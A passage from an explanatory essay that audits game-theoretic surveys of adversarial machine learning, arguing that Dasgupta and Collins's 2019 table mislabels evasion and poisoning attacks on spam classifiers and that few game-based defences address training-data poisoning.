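The survey gives reasons for caution about game theory itself. An equilibrium may not exist or may take too long to compute, and an equilibrium strategy can miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. In the earlier game with two detectors, if the attacker always uses method 1, the defender's equilibrium strategy still catches 60% of attacks, while running detector A every time would catch 90%. But Zhou and colleagues warn that departing from the equilibrium is risky unless the defender has good reason to think the opponent is playing badly.

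Two parts of the survey are less reliable. It presents Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 theorem on unique equilibria as proved and doesn't cite the 2012 paper that corrected it. A box headed "Real World Adversarial Attacks" describes researchers who took control of a car's brakes and engine through its internal network, but they attacked the car's networked components, not a learned classifier.

### A survey that starts from poisoning

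In the abstract of *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity Tasks*, Dasgupta and Collins (2019) first say that learning algorithms have a "critical vulnerability" because an adversary can deliberately alter the training data to cause errors. They then present game theory as a way to make the algorithms robust, so a reader would reasonably expect a survey of defences against poisoning.

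Their main table compares 20 works in eight rows. They use the older terms "causative" for attacks on training data and "exploratory" for attacks on a finished classifier. Grouped by type of attack, the table contains:

| Attack, according to the table | Number of works | Field of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | 1 | Spam |
| Exploratory: changing the values of future inputs | 11 | Spam |
| Exploratory: removing features from future inputs | 3 | Spam |
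| Exploratory: mixing valid and adversarial inputs | 3 | Spam for two, none given for one |
| Exploratory: counterfeiting valid inputs | 1 | Images |
| Exploratory: attacking the test set only | 1 | Stock prices |

By Dasgupta and Collins's count, 19 of the 20 works in their survey concern attacks on a trained classifier. They label only the 2004 spam game causative, meaning that the attacker alters the training data. That label is wrong because the game's spammer disguises messages sent to a trained filter. Dasgupta and Collins themselves describe the adversary as changing the features of inputs.

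Mei and Zhu's paper on machine teaching is also misclassified, in the other direction. It is among the 11 works on changing future inputs, although its title refers to "training-set attacks" and Dasgupta and Collins correctly describe it in their text as a study of causative attacks.

With both entries corrected, the table still lists one work on poisoning and 19 on other attacks. In the poisoning work, Mei and Zhu calculate how a poisoner can best mislead a learner, not how the learner can use a game to resist. The corrected table therefore contains no game-based defence against altered training data.

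At least three other entries are not defences either. Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds low-cost ways past a classifier, and Dasgupta and Collins say it is not based on a game. An extension by Nelson and colleagues also searches for evasions. The entry on counterfeit inputs is the original paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce realistic images and another to tell them from real ones. Dasgupta and Collins acknowledge that the main achievement of these networks was creating convincing counterfeits, not making classifiers more robust.

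The table also covers few applications. It lists spam filtering as the field of testing for 17 of the 20 works, and malware or network intrusion for none, although the survey is about cybersecurity in general.

### What the table says about the attacker's knowledge

Another column of the table records what the attacker knows about the defender. For 17 works, Dasgupta and Collins enter "no information" about the defender's payoffs, costs or classifier. This is wrong for several of them:

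- In the 2011 Stackelberg game of Brückner and Scheffer, the sender sees the filter before responding.
- In machine teaching, the attacker knows how the learner will respond to each dataset.
- In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, both players know all the costs.

These errors could mislead a defender who uses the table to choose a method. For example, a limit on the number of messages may slow an attacker who must send test messages to learn how the filter works, but it does nothing against one who already knows.

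The survey is also inconsistent about whether attackers usually have this knowledge. To explain why the defender should move first, Dasgupta and Collins say that most real spam and traffic filters make their algorithms public, but when discussing future research, they say that the classifier is usually confidential. Brückner and colleagues also took the view in 2012 that it is usually confidential.

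The two statements could be compatible if providers publish the type of algorithm but keep the trained filter secret. The attacker would then know the learning method but not the scores it produced, and the choice of game would depend on how easily the attacker could estimate those scores.

### Why evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse

Part of the confusion comes from the fact that altered examples can enter the training data in different ways. Suppose a spammer adds "conference" to an advertisement:

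- If the aim is to get this advertisement past the current filter, the attack is evasion.
- If the filter's owner later finds the advertisement, labels it as spam and trains on it, a disguised input has entered the training data, though the spammer never intended it to.
- If the owner invents such advertisements and trains on them in advance, the defender has altered the training data as a precaution.
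- If the spammer sends messages containing "conference" so that the retrained filter will block real conference invitations, the attack is poisoning.

The defender may get much the same training example in all four cases. In a game-theoretic model, the cases differ in who chose the example and what that player hoped to gain.

The defender's precaution in the third case is called adversarial training. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* describes it as an approximate solution to

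min over θ of the sum over training examples of [max over δ of the loss on (*x*ᵢ + δ)],

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and δ is a change to the input *x*ᵢ that costs at most ε. The formula contains altered training examples, but the defender creates them to prepare for evasion. A poisoner would instead choose examples to make the resulting θ worse.

Dasgupta and Collins define a causative attack as one in which the adversary modifies data that the learner uses in further training. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game wants each message delivered and doesn't choose messages to influence a later filter. The game could still fit the definition on a loose reading, because Dalvi and colleagues let the contest continue for many rounds and the filter adjusted to disguised spam.

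### What the table leaves out

The survey's text discusses four papers in which the attacker moves first, including Liu and Chawla's game over altered training data, but its table omits all four. Even if all four counted as poisoning, the corrected total would be only five of 24 works.

The title of another cited paper, by Park, Weimer and Lee, describes a way "to deal with attacks on training data". The paper is cited only in the discussion of open problems, to illustrate an attacker who can change features by a limited amount.

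Dasgupta and Collins published their survey in 2019, the same year as Ou and Samavi's filtering game and before most of the games over repeated training. But Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already used a minimax argument to bound the damage from poisoning in 2017, and Zhang and Zhu had published games over altered training data in 2017 and 2018. Dasgupta and Collins cite none of this earlier work.

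### What the surveys contributed

The surveys are still useful for comparing assumptions. Authors who describe a defence as a game have to state what each player wants, what each can change, who moves first and what each knows. These assumptions are often easy to miss when a paper only reports that a classifier is "robust". Dasgupta and Collins put their assumptions in a table, which made the audit above possible.

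Zhou and colleagues also drew attention to defenders who face several types of attacker. In their own method, the defender solves a separate Stackelberg game for each type, which produces a set of classifiers. A second game then sets the probability of using each classifier. This is more realistic than preparing for a single attacker, but the defender still needs a list of attacker types. The attackers in the model also alter test inputs rather than training data.

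Dasgupta and Collins identified several gaps that later researchers worked on. They noted that most models included only one interaction with the attacker, and suggested repeated games in which the defender learns from earlier rounds. The trimming game of 2024 and the adaptive federated defence of Li and colleagues both use repeated interaction. Dasgupta and Collins also wanted models of attackers with limited resources, and of data that become less trustworthy as attacks get past the classifier.

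This later work strengthens the case for studying poisoning as a game. It doesn't show that the defences in the 2019 table work against poisoning, because their designers assumed the defender could learn from clean data.

### The argument in later books and papers

*Game Theory and Machine Learning for Cyber Security* (Kamhoua, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2021) contains 24 chapters on both subjects. In its description of the book, the publisher promises "a comprehensive suite of solutions" to technical problems in applying them to computer security, and lists data poisoning among the weaknesses that remain in machine learning.

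In the detailed table of contents of *Game Theory and Machine Learning for Cyber Security*, however, no chapter or section heading mentions poisoning. The chapter on game theory and adversarial learning, by Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, covers free-range and restrained attacks and a game with several types of attacker. Many of the other chapters on games concern honeypots, network defence and the manipulation of sensors.

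The chapter closest to poisoning is Huang and Zhu's, on reinforcement learning. Their attacker falsifies the cost signals a system uses to evaluate its actions. If a network controller receives falsely high costs for isolating an infected machine, it may learn to leave the machine connected. This attack changes what the system learns, but it differs from adding emails to a spam filter's training set.

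Another 2021 book, Dasgupta, Collins and Mittu's *Adversary-Aware Learning Techniques and Trends in Cybersecurity*, also presents game theory as a defence for learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision*, by Zhou's co-author Xi (2021), is a broader overview that does not focus on games. It lists poisoning first among the main categories of attack.

Some papers still do not clearly distinguish the two attacks, including the 2026 paper on faster algorithms for Stackelberg prediction games. Other recent game-theoretic papers directly model poisoning, including the 2026 paper on vehicle safety messages, so the label "game-theoretic defence" no longer indicates which attack a paper addresses.

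### What organisations report

The gap matters mainly because organisations worry about poisoning. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their learning systems, detect attacks and respond to them. According to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), poisoning was these organisations' largest concern.

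This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that evasion is easier. An organisation may worry more about a rarer attack if it does lasting damage or is harder to notice. A disguised email that gets past a filter is one missed message, but a poisoned filter can keep misclassifying mail until somebody finds the cause and retrains the filter.

Interviews about which attacks worry organisations also don't measure how often those attacks happen, and 28 organisations are too few to estimate a rate. Nevertheless, *A practical perspective on adversarial machine learning* later based its questionnaire on the six attacks ranked highest in Siva Kumar and colleagues' interviews, including poisoning.

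There is less evidence of actual attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* cites 15 interviews in which Bieringer and colleagues found signs of "rudimentary" attacks on AI systems. The players in most of these games calculate a best response to a classifier, but a rudimentary attacker may not. A defender who prepares only for the optimal attack could lose accuracy unnecessarily, as the Nash spam filter did when senders left their messages unchanged.

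The lack of detection tools is a particular problem for game-theoretic defences. To set up a game, the defender has to estimate what attackers want, what resources their attacks require and how often they attack. An organisation that can't detect poisoning has no reliable record for these estimates. A certified defence avoids some of them but still requires a poisoning budget, which is an assumed limit on how much of the training data the attacker can alter.

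The surveys by Sinha, Vorobeychik, Zhou and Dasgupta and their co-authors give no example of a spam filter, malware scanner or learned intrusion detector in regular use that was designed using game theory. The deployed systems they describe schedule patrols and inspections. Their evidence on classifiers comes from theory and from experiments with stored data or simulated attackers.

### Official terminology

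The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues published for NIST in March 2025 gives defenders a clearer vocabulary than the 2019 survey does. Its definitions classify the 2004 spam attack as evasion and the attack in machine teaching as poisoning.

NIST says the taxonomy is meant to establish a common language for other standards and future practice guides. Its keywords include data poisoning, evasion and attack mitigation, but not game theory, though keywords are only a rough guide to a document's contents. A shared vocabulary doesn't commit NIST to any particular method of designing a classifier, but it makes it easier to check whether a proposed defence and the attack it is supposed to stop belong to the same stage of learning.
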